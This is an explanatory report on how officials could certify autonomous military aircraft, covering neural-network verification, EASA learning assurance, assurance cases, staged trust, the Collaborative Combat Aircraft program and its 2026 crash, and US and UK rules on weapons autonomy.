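Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers so that officials can ask for different evidence about each. The reactions layer handles low-level control, responding directly to the system's surroundings. The rules layer contains the specific rules the system must follow. The principles layer contains broader, prioritized statements for situations the rules don't settle.

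| Layer | On a landing helicopter | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Holding a hover in gusting wind | Control analysis, simulation and flight test |
| Rules | The landing tests and airspace rules | Model checking against each rule |
| Principles | Protecting people comes before saving the aircraft | Agreement on the ranking, then proof that the engine follows it |

The division into layers helps because officials already know how to assess an autopilot, so most of the new work lies in the upper two layers. The principles layer is the hardest to assess because a proof can show that the engine follows a ranking, but not that the ranking is right. Fisher and colleagues point out that different authorities may choose different rankings. In Germany, they write, a driver may not exceed the speed limit even to save a life.

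Fisher and colleagues say that engineers can't yet turn written standards directly into specifications that a checking tool can use. A person also has to translate the standards for the rules layer before any proof can start, and if the translation is wrong, the proof will be about the wrong rule even if it is valid.

### A proof about a neural network

Engineers can also prove some properties of a neural network, even though people can't interpret its weights. The best-known result concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original design looked up the right manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Developers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table using less than 3 megabytes.

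Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined these networks in *Reluplex*. Each has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not, so every unit is either on or off. If an engineer fixes which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by considering both states of a unit only when it has to.

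The tool proved, for instance, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the networks examined never advise that there is no conflict. This holds for every input in the stated range, which testing could not establish. The tool also found inputs for which networks broke other rules, and it ran out of time on one rule.

That proof, however, covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast. It covers the advice at one moment and doesn't show whether following that advice for the next half-minute would keep the aircraft apart. The networks are also tiny, with only five numbers as inputs.

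Later tools can handle much larger networks, but for a network that looks at a landing site, the main obstacle is describing in numbers what it might see. Nobody can write "a person under a camouflage net" as a range of values for a million pixels, the way an engineer can write "an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead" as a range of numbers. For image networks, engineers usually prove only that the answer for one particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

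Even a correct proof may not hold for the software that runs on the aircraft. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic could make a neural network give wrong answers on inputs where a verification tool had guaranteed right ones.

### What lies outside the proof

A proof that TALOS never plans a route through a known obstacle would not have kept it away from the trees missing from its height map. Such a proof covers only the model and the engine's beliefs, so an official also needs evidence that those beliefs are usually true.

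Proofs are also expensive. AIAA reports that investment in formal methods and digital engineering has not greatly reduced the cost of verification, so a program has to choose where to use proofs. The monitor, the switch and the rules for breaking off a landing are good candidates because they are small and a mistake in them could kill someone.

### Learning assurance

For perception, the most developed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA had proposed "learning assurance", which moves the focus of assurance from the code to the data and the learning process. EASA sees the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a component trained on a sample of data will perform well enough on new data.

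Engineers draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process adds steps for data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W:

1. The developers set the component's requirements and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work. For a camera this includes brightness and the blur from vibration.
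2. They collect, label and prepare the data, and check the result against written quality requirements.
3. They train the model and verify its performance.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not harmed its behaviour.
5. A separate verification step reviews the data and the learning. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes it as a final gate before ordinary requirements-based verification of the larger system.

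In its detailed guidance of March 2024, EASA asks developers to record where the data came from, how people labelled it, and whether it is complete and representative. They must keep three separate sets: one to train the model, one to compare and adjust candidate models, and one for the final test. But if a helicopter films one clearing for a minute and the developers divide the images among these sets at random, the final test will consist of near-copies of the training images.

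EASA also wants developers to estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the data used in development and the error in service:

*E*out = *E*in + gap

Suppose a network misses people in 0.5% of its training images and in 1% of new test images (100 of 10,000, each showing a person). Allowing for chance, the developers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on new images is below about 1.2%, so they would assume a gap of 0.7 percentage points between training and new images. That figure goes into the safety assessment. If it is too high, they can change the training or redesign the system around the network.

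EASA warns that such error rates are averages. In this example, one image in 200 might show a person under camouflage netting, and the network might miss the person every time. Those images would account for half of the misses, but the 1% average would not reveal this. EASA therefore suggests that developers look for conditions where errors cluster, then limit the system's use in those conditions or add other protection. It also concedes that it is still difficult to relate probabilities in machine learning to a safety analysis.

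A military service has particular trouble collecting representative data because it can film landing zones in Virginia and California, but not under the conditions of a future war. A network may meet every data objective and still have been trained for the wrong place, so the clearance has to specify the places and seasons that the data covers.

### Where the civil guidance stands in late 2026

Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept no learned components at the two highest software assurance levels, which apply when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A network that alone decided whether a landing site was free of people would probably fall within those levels, yet it is the kind of component an official most wants to assess. To use one, a designer would have to add safeguards outside the network so that its errors could not cause an accident by themselves.

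That guidance also covers only AI that assists or cooperates with people. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that would extend it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would adapt it to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

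A joint committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed in 2019, is preparing the matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. The committee has also covered the use of formal methods, according to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), so proofs and learning assurance may eventually appear in one approval.

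### What military authorities have taken up

The National Airworthiness Council's AI working group, the joint government body that endorsed the 2021 refuelling scheme, held another summit in 2022. Parry, Costello and colleagues (2023) published a six-page record of it, *The National Airworthiness Council artificial intelligence working group (NACAIWG) summit proceedings 2022*.

Much of the later naval work has followed the refuelling example. University of Maryland's *Donald "Bucket" Costello III* lists a 2024 paper that sets out a development life cycle for a neural network that helps an aircraft refuel. The work was presented to a US Army airworthiness group on AI in October 2024. Other papers on the list compare a network trained on laboratory images with real flight-test data, and examine how the environment affects its performance. These papers address, for one task, the questions behind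 EASA's demand for representative data.

Proceedings, papers and briefings can influence an official, but they don't bind a program as a standard does. The services could also borrow from the civil guidance. EASA's refusal to accept learned parts at the highest levels doesn't bind NAVAIR, which can accept a risk that a civil regulator could not. But it shows that a regulator with years of work on the subject does not yet know what evidence would be enough.

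### Putting the evidence into one argument

An official may have a proof about the decision rules, a miss rate for the detector, a record of monitor takeovers and a few hundred landings. None of these shows that the helicopter is safe to clear. AIAA describes airworthiness as confidence shared by the designer, operator and certifying authority, which they reach by exchanging information. An assurance case gives them something definite to discuss.

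An assurance case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also records the doubts that would defeat the claim if they proved right, and how the team has answered them. Britain's Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the aircraft it regulates.

For an autonomous supply helicopter, the top claim might be that in fewer than one in 10,000 daylight landings at dry, open sites, the helicopter will head for a person and fail to stop. Part of the case could look like this.

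| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The engine never descends towards a person it has detected | Model checking of the program that flies | Its picture of the site is out of date |
| The detector misses fewer than 1.2% of people | 10,000 test images, kept separate from training | Most of the images come from a few sites |
| The monitor stops most approaches that the detector gets wrong | Forced takeovers with an independent radar | Dust blinds both sensors |
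| Sites in service resemble the test sites | Surveys of the planned landing zones | An enemy lays netting |
| The landing rules describe a safe landing | Hazard analysis, and pilots' review of chosen sites | Pilots keep rejecting permitted sites |

The argument can reduce the amount of testing. If someone is standing at the engine's intended landing spot on one landing in 20, and each landing counts as a single look by the detector, the helicopter would head for a person on at most 1/20 × 1.2% = 0.06% of landings, or six in 10,000. To meet the claim, the monitor must stop at least five in six of these approaches. Seventeen successful takeovers in a row would support that with 95% confidence, since (5/6)¹⁷ is about 0.045. Testing the complete helicopter against the same target would take about 30,000 landings without a failure.

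The saving is real, but it depends on assumptions. The 17 takeovers must be a fair sample of the scenes in which the detector fails, so the team should recreate scenes from the 100 images the detector missed. The figure of one landing in 20 needs separate evidence. If the official has 95% confidence in each of the three figures, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. The calculation covers only people on the site, so the case must address wires and slopes separately.

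Laying the case out this way also shows where more work would help. For example, images from 50 new sites might help with the detector, but another month of model checking would not.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pass over evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

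The best-known example comes from British military aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying.

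Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. The Nimrod loss is therefore evidence that a safety case can fail badly when its authors already believe the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for abandoning safety cases.

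The bias may also be present where there is no written case. Michael Holloway of NASA has argued that DO-178C contains an implicit assurance case. For ordinary software this does little harm, because long experience supports the unstated argument. For a neural network the argument fails at tracing and coverage, and a team that simply completed the checklist might not notice, whereas a critic could at least challenge a written argument.

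Defenders of assurance cases have tried to make criticism part of the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask those writing a case to record possible defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, and resolve each one. A 1984 psychology experiment offers some support. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students mixed evidence on capital punishment. Asking the students to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but it fell considerably when they were asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

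Those participants were students judging a political question, not contractors whose payment depends on the answer. There is less direct evidence about assurance cases, and it is unfavorable. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases in 2006 and found faulty reasoning in all of them. Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that aircraft with assurance cases have fewer accidents than aircraft without them.

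An official can still reduce the risk with little effort. The people who look for defeaters should not work for the program, and finding one should count as success. They should see the failed tests as well as the passed ones, and choose some new tests themselves. Before those tests begin, the program should write down which results would make it withdraw the claim. For example, TALOS's developers could have written before the desert flights that refusing two usable landing zones in a day would count against the engine. The first flight could then have tested their case for the engine as well as the helicopter itself.

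## Can a decision engine earn trust in stages, as a pilot does?

An assurance case covers an aircraft as it is on one date, but the Navy comes to trust a pilot over several years of training and supervised flying. A service could introduce a decision engine in the same way, by giving it a little authority, observing how it performs and then giving it more. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, examined a version of this idea in 2019, asking how regulators might adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems.

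| Stage | A pilot | A decision engine | What an official could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded tasks | Trains in a simulator, then in the air | Chooses sites in simulation, then on a range | Flights over empty land |
| Check flights | Flies with an examiner who sets surprise problems | Faces sites and failures that its developers have not seen | An interim clearance with a safety pilot |
| Supervised service | Flies real missions as second pilot | Flies real missions while a person can overrule it | Missions with a supervisor |
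| Wider authority | Commands the aircraft | Acts alone in conditions that its record covers | A larger clearance envelope |

A commander can also withdraw a pilot's qualification. An official could do the equivalent by shrinking the engine's clearance envelope after a bad decision.

With this approach, early mistakes happen where they do the least harm. Supervised service could also supply evidence that a test team can't. Checking a target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 landings requires 30,000 landings. If 50 helicopters each made four landings a day on supply missions, they would reach that total in 150 days, at the kinds of sites where the engine will work.

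A cautious service could begin by running the engine without connecting it to the controls. The crew lands the helicopter as usual, the engine records where it would have landed, and analysts study the differences. This is cheap and safe, but it doesn't test how the engine handles the results of its own choices.

However the program starts, it has to count the supervisor's interventions as well as accidents. If an engine heads for a dangerous landing once in 5,000 landings and a supervisor stops 19 of every 20, the fleet will have one accident in 100,000 landings. That is ten times better than a target of one in 10,000, but an official who then removed the supervisor would raise the accident rate twentyfold, to one in 5,000, and miss the target.

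### What a pass tells the examiner

A pilot's check flight covers only a handful of emergencies, yet commanders reasonably treat a pass as evidence that the pilot can handle others. This is reasonable because people share many abilities. Someone who can spot a child beside a landing zone in Virginia can also spot one in the snow in Norway, and no examiner would think to test this. Pilots also go wrong in familiar ways that examiners know to look for, such as getting tired, fixating on one instrument or pressing on in bad weather because they want to get home.

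An engine can pass the same flight while lacking an ability that the examiner took for granted. One of Ortiz and colleagues' models started choosing the wrong roof because a picture had a wider margin. Pilots don't make that mistake, so an examination designed for them would not test for it.

The meaning of a pass also depends on who takes the test. Suppose 90% of pilots who reach their check flight are ready to command, and 95% of the ready pilots pass, along with 30% of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a pilot is ready from 90% to about 97%. If only 10% of candidates were ready, a pass would raise that chance to only about 26%. The Navy has decades of records on pilots who completed its training, but a new kind of decision engine doesn't belong to any group with a record like that.

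Examiners of software do have advantages over examiners of pilots. In simulation, they can repeat a check flight 10,000 times with small changes to the wind or to where people are standing, and find out how close the engine came to failing. They can also return to the moment before a bad decision and see what would have prevented it. Repeating a flight reveals less about a pilot, who would remember what happened the first time. Examiners also have to pass each pilot individually, but can pass every identical copy of an engine at once, provided the aircraft and sensors are alike too.

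### The same fault in every aircraft

Identical copies of a program share its faults. If each of 500 pilots independently has a 1% chance of some dangerous habit, about five will have it, and a squadron can correct or ground them. If 500 aircraft use one program with a 1% chance of an equivalent fault, there is a 99% chance that none of them has it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is five in both cases, but a service that loses five pilots can still fight, while one that has to ground all 500 aircraft may not be able to.

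In February 2007, several F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation systems at the same time when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii, but aircraft without pilots would have needed another way to get home. Engineers corrected the software within days.

A service can install each new version on a few aircraft first. This helps much more against a fault that a single event, such as a date change or a new jammer, would trigger in every aircraft at once than against one that appears at random. With a random fault, the service would probably ground the fleet after the first accident or two, however many aircraft had the new version, so the slow release would save few aircraft. It would also take longer to reveal the fault. If the fault appears on one flight in 1,000, ten aircraft that each fly once a day would need about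 300 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it, while 500 aircraft would need about six.

### What an update does to the record

The Navy can keep track of a pilot with a yearly evaluation because people change slowly, but an update can change a decision engine overnight and cast doubt on its whole test record.

Engineers can keep part of the old version's safety record by replaying its sensor data through the new version. For example, the old version may have made 30,000 landings without a dangerous failure, and the replay may show that the new version would have made the same choices in 99% of them. The old landings still support those choices. The team then flies 300 landings of the kind where the choices differ. If all 300 are safe, the official can be 95% confident that the new version fails on fewer than 1% of such landings. Because these landings make up 1% of the total, their failures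 would add less than 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, to the overall failure rate.

Replay is far cheaper than flying 30,000 landings again, but it has to be realistic. Recorded data is of little use after the point where the new version would have made a different decision, such as turning left instead of right. A retrained neural network may also give slightly different answers in almost every case, so little of the old version's record would still apply.

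### Should the engine decide as a pilot would?

The naval officers who rejected TALOS compared its decisions with those of a qualified pilot. Commanders know how to make this comparison and can make it on every flight, whereas accidents are too rare for them to learn much from.

But the comparison with a pilot can penalise good decisions and excuse bad ones. TALOS landed safely in a dust cloud that might have led a pilot to break off the approach. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times. The program often attacked head-on with its gun, which would fail a student pilot because Air Force training rules forbid the manoeuvre due to the risk of collision. The manoeuvre might be sensible for an expendable drone in a war, but it would be a terrible choice in an exercise with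 crewed aircraft.

Outcomes are a better standard than resemblance to a pilot, because a clearance is meant to prevent harm and resemblance is only a sign that the aircraft will avoid it. Outcomes depend partly on luck, though. A helicopter could land dangerously close to a crowd many times before it hurt anyone. Testers can allow for this by measuring the margin each decision left, such as the distance to the nearest person or the fuel remaining at touchdown. They can do this on every flight, including those without an accident.

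Resemblance to a human pilot still matters where people have to predict what the aircraft will do. A pilot flying beside a drone, for example, needs to know which way it is likely to turn. But an engine landing on an empty field does no harm by picking a spot that a pilot would not have chosen.

### Supervised flights by the X-47B and X-62A

On 22 April 2015, the X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight. It steered its probe into the drogue of a contractor's tanker off the coast of Maryland and Virginia and received more than 4,000 pounds of fuel. The Navy flew this test under an interim clearance, with people supervising. The X-47B was a demonstrator that never entered service, so officials did not have to decide what evidence would justify letting it refuel unsupervised.

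The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA and the Air Force began flying it with machine-learned dogfighting software in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. These progressed much as an instructor would build up a student's training, starting with defensive positions, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other.

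Safety pilots were aboard throughout. DARPA and the Air Force reported in April 2024 that these pilots had not needed to switch the software off during the dogfights, but did not reveal which side won. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. It could work at this pace because a pilot was ready to take control, so the flights are much better evidence for further supervised flying than for removing the pilot. No version of the software flew long enough to build much of a record of its own.

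### Mission software that the Air Force can replace

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October and that, according to Anduril, it flew semi-autonomously rather than by remote control.

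Each aircraft has two kinds of software. The flight autonomy software handles the basics of flying and includes the autopilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The mission autonomy software acts as an "AI pilot" that takes basic directions from a human and chooses specific manoeuvres. Of the two, it is closer to a decision engine. Shield AI's mission autonomy software can reroute an aircraft around a no-fly zone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

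The Air Force owns the architecture that connects the mission software to the flight software, so it can move mission software between aircraft and change suppliers. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A has already switched between Shield AI's and Anduril's software during a single flight. The aircraft's maker remains responsible for integrating the mission software with the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

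This division could mean that a certification official doesn't have to re-examine the flight controls each time the mission software changes, as long as the flight software refuses any command that would endanger the aircraft. The YFQ-42A has a "system validator" for this purpose. Trimble's *Nascent U.S. CCA Designs Head For Growing Export Market* describes it as letting operators install different suppliers' software without compromising the flight controls. But the flight software could still permit an unwise command, such as flying level towards a friendly jet, which is well within the limits of the flight controls. Officials therefore need separate evidence about each new version of the mission software, including how it behaves around other aircraft.

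Certification officials will have several decision engines to consider. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and chose six companies to compete over the mission software for six years. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are in the first six-month round. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the service plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only for software that gives it a useful combat capability. The Air Force therefore began buying the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the primary supplier of their mission software. This order is normal for crewed aircraft because a system for qualifying their pilots already exists, but mission software has no equivalent system that the public can examine.

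Choosing a single primary supplier would also bring back the risk of a fault shared across the fleet. The Air Force can license software from the other suppliers in the pool, and keeping more than one supplier's software in regular use would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May.

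The fault was therefore in the flight software, not in the "AI pilot". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design made for this prototype. A validator that checks the mission software's commands gives no protection when the flight software carrying them out has the wrong weight for the aircraft. An official who concentrated on the AI pilot could miss an ordinary fault in the flight software that everything else depends on.

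Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said that the response to the crash supported its policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying that this speeds up the program. The policy makes sense for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, and student pilots start in a simulator for the same reason. But the crash only partly supports the policy. It revealed a fault before the aircraft entered service, but a design review or ground test might have found the same fault without losing an aircraft.

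The pause in flying did not affect the YFQ-44A, which has a different maker. Airmen from an experimental unit flew it from Edwards Air Force Base that same week. Because the program had bought two types, the fault did not stop all of its flying.

### How far has the software's authority grown?

The Air Force has been expanding the aircraft's role in steps. DefenseScoop describes a February 2026 test in which, General Atomics reported, a ground operator sent commands to the YFQ-42A in an "autonomy mode", using mission software by Collins. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents Shield AI's software as having started semi-autonomous flights on the YFQ-44 as well. But Shield AI said on 13 February that it expected to begin those tests in the coming months, so the Air Force seems to have announced the flights before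 they began.

In the April exercise, ordinary service members operated the YFQ-44A, rather than engineers or test pilots. In July, the same unit flew several sorties a day from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command's EOU*. This resembles the move from developmental to operational testing.

In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. The pilot gave broad instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, as ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports. The demonstration involved only one collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The Air Force plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032, when pilots may have less attention to spare for each one.

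The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target in a test that the Air Force announced in July. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired one from an internal bay in November. Both aircraft were then due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026).

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its announcement of the July firing, the U.S. Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon and that this person will keep command of the aircraft at all times. Once a pilot has set the parameters, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence itself. The announcement does not explain what the aircraft will do if it loses its link to the operator, when it cannot receive a decision about weapons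 but still has to decide where to fly.

Australia has followed a similar course with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone over South Australia with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft supervised the Ghost Bat and authorised the shot. The E-7A also had other work to do. Boeing's account leaves out the evidence that persuaded officials to allow the flight.

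### What is public about the American clearances?

Each CCA flight needed approval, but the Air Force has disclosed very little about the grounds for approving them. Before the missile tests, the aircraft flew with inert weapons so that engineers could check airworthiness and safety. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* said the team was following the same approach as every other aircraft test program. The official was referring to matters such as structural strength and flight characteristics, which engineers have long known how to test, and not to the mission software's decisions.

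After the crash, General Atomics said that "technical authorities" had endorsed the new autopilot software, and Helfrich said the program had cleared the YFQ-42A to fly again. Neither named the authorities, the criteria or the tests. The Air Force also has not made public its reasons for clearing either aircraft to act on its mission software's decisions.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, can authorise flights by its own research aircraft under delegated authority. But that arrangement covers aircraft flown for science and technology, and the Air Force has not said that it used this route for the CCA. Secrecy is normal for a combat aircraft, and the unpublished evidence may be very good, but an official in another service can't use it as a precedent for approving a decision engine.

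### Do takeovers measure the software or the supervisor?

Officials who rely on supervised service have to know what it means when a supervisor takes control. Wang, Hou and colleagues studied this question in Canada in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025). Their aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself using software from the company Ribbit. It could fly with a safety pilot aboard or with a remote pilot watching from the ground.

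Ribbit had collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023 while it developed the software. Wang and colleagues later asked three of the test engineers and two of the test pilots to watch the cockpit videos and flight data, and to estimate how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust they had needed to leave the software in control. On this model, a person takes over when

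trust < threshold.

The threshold was very low during taxiing and rose during takeoff, when the pilots kept a hand over the switch to disengage the software. It was highest during landing. In cruise the software always held its path more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust in it slowly grew.

Some takeovers had little to do with safety. The software accelerated and braked gently on the ground, which the engineers considered correct, but pilots who had come to test something else sometimes grew impatient and taxied the aircraft themselves. In another kind of test, the aircraft had to pitch and roll rapidly so that engineers could measure its response. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

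An official who counts takeovers therefore measures the pilots' patience and nerves as well as the software. If a pilot's trust stays at 0.6 while the threshold rises from 0.3 in cruise to 0.7 on landing, the pilot takes over on landing although the software is no worse. The official should compare takeovers within the same phase of flight and not treat hundreds of calm hours in cruise as grounds for unsupervised landings. It would also help to record the reason for each takeover and then simulate what the software would have done next.

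The study is weak evidence about how much trust changes. Participants rated their past feelings from recordings, partly by when they had disengaged the software and how tense they looked. The reasoning is therefore somewhat circular, because disengagements are treated as both a sign of low trust and a result of it. The study had only five participants, the flights were routine, and five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust after the fact and that models of this kind can't yet predict it numerically. The behaviour on the videos is more dependable than the curves, and it is enough to show that pilots don't take over for safety reasons alone.

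### The rules on weapons and artificial intelligence

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. Both editions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain why the Pentagon chose the word "judgment" instead of "control". An American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has control but exercises hardly any judgment. Much of the judgment can come earlier, when people design and test the weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish the direct control of an operator who can override the machine from this earlier,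 indirect control, which a certification official also exercises.

The directive requires realistic testing and rigorous checks of hardware and software. Under the 2023 edition, developers must test a system again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. A CCA that fires only when a human decides it should would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon and not need this review. The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, so it would not apply to a supply helicopter that chose its own landing sites. Airworthiness officials would have to judge that helicopter under their ordinary rules, even though a bad landing could kill people.

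In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority makes the airworthiness rules. A senior officer called a duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life from each aircraft, and must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. General Atomics announced in 2025 that the Authority had certified its Protector drone, which a crew flies from the ground, after assessing it against a NATO standard. Outsiders can read that standard to see what kinds of evidence it requires, but they can't do the same for the CCA.

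The Ministry of Defence added rules for artificial intelligence in JSP 936, published in November 2024. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI, and teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. A 2022 policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. These rules apply alongside the airworthiness regulations. The Authority's regulations for uncrewed aircraft are written on the assumption that there is a remote pilot, so a duty holder who wanted to fly a helicopter without one would probably have to agree with the Authority on who, or what, would take over the pilot's duties.
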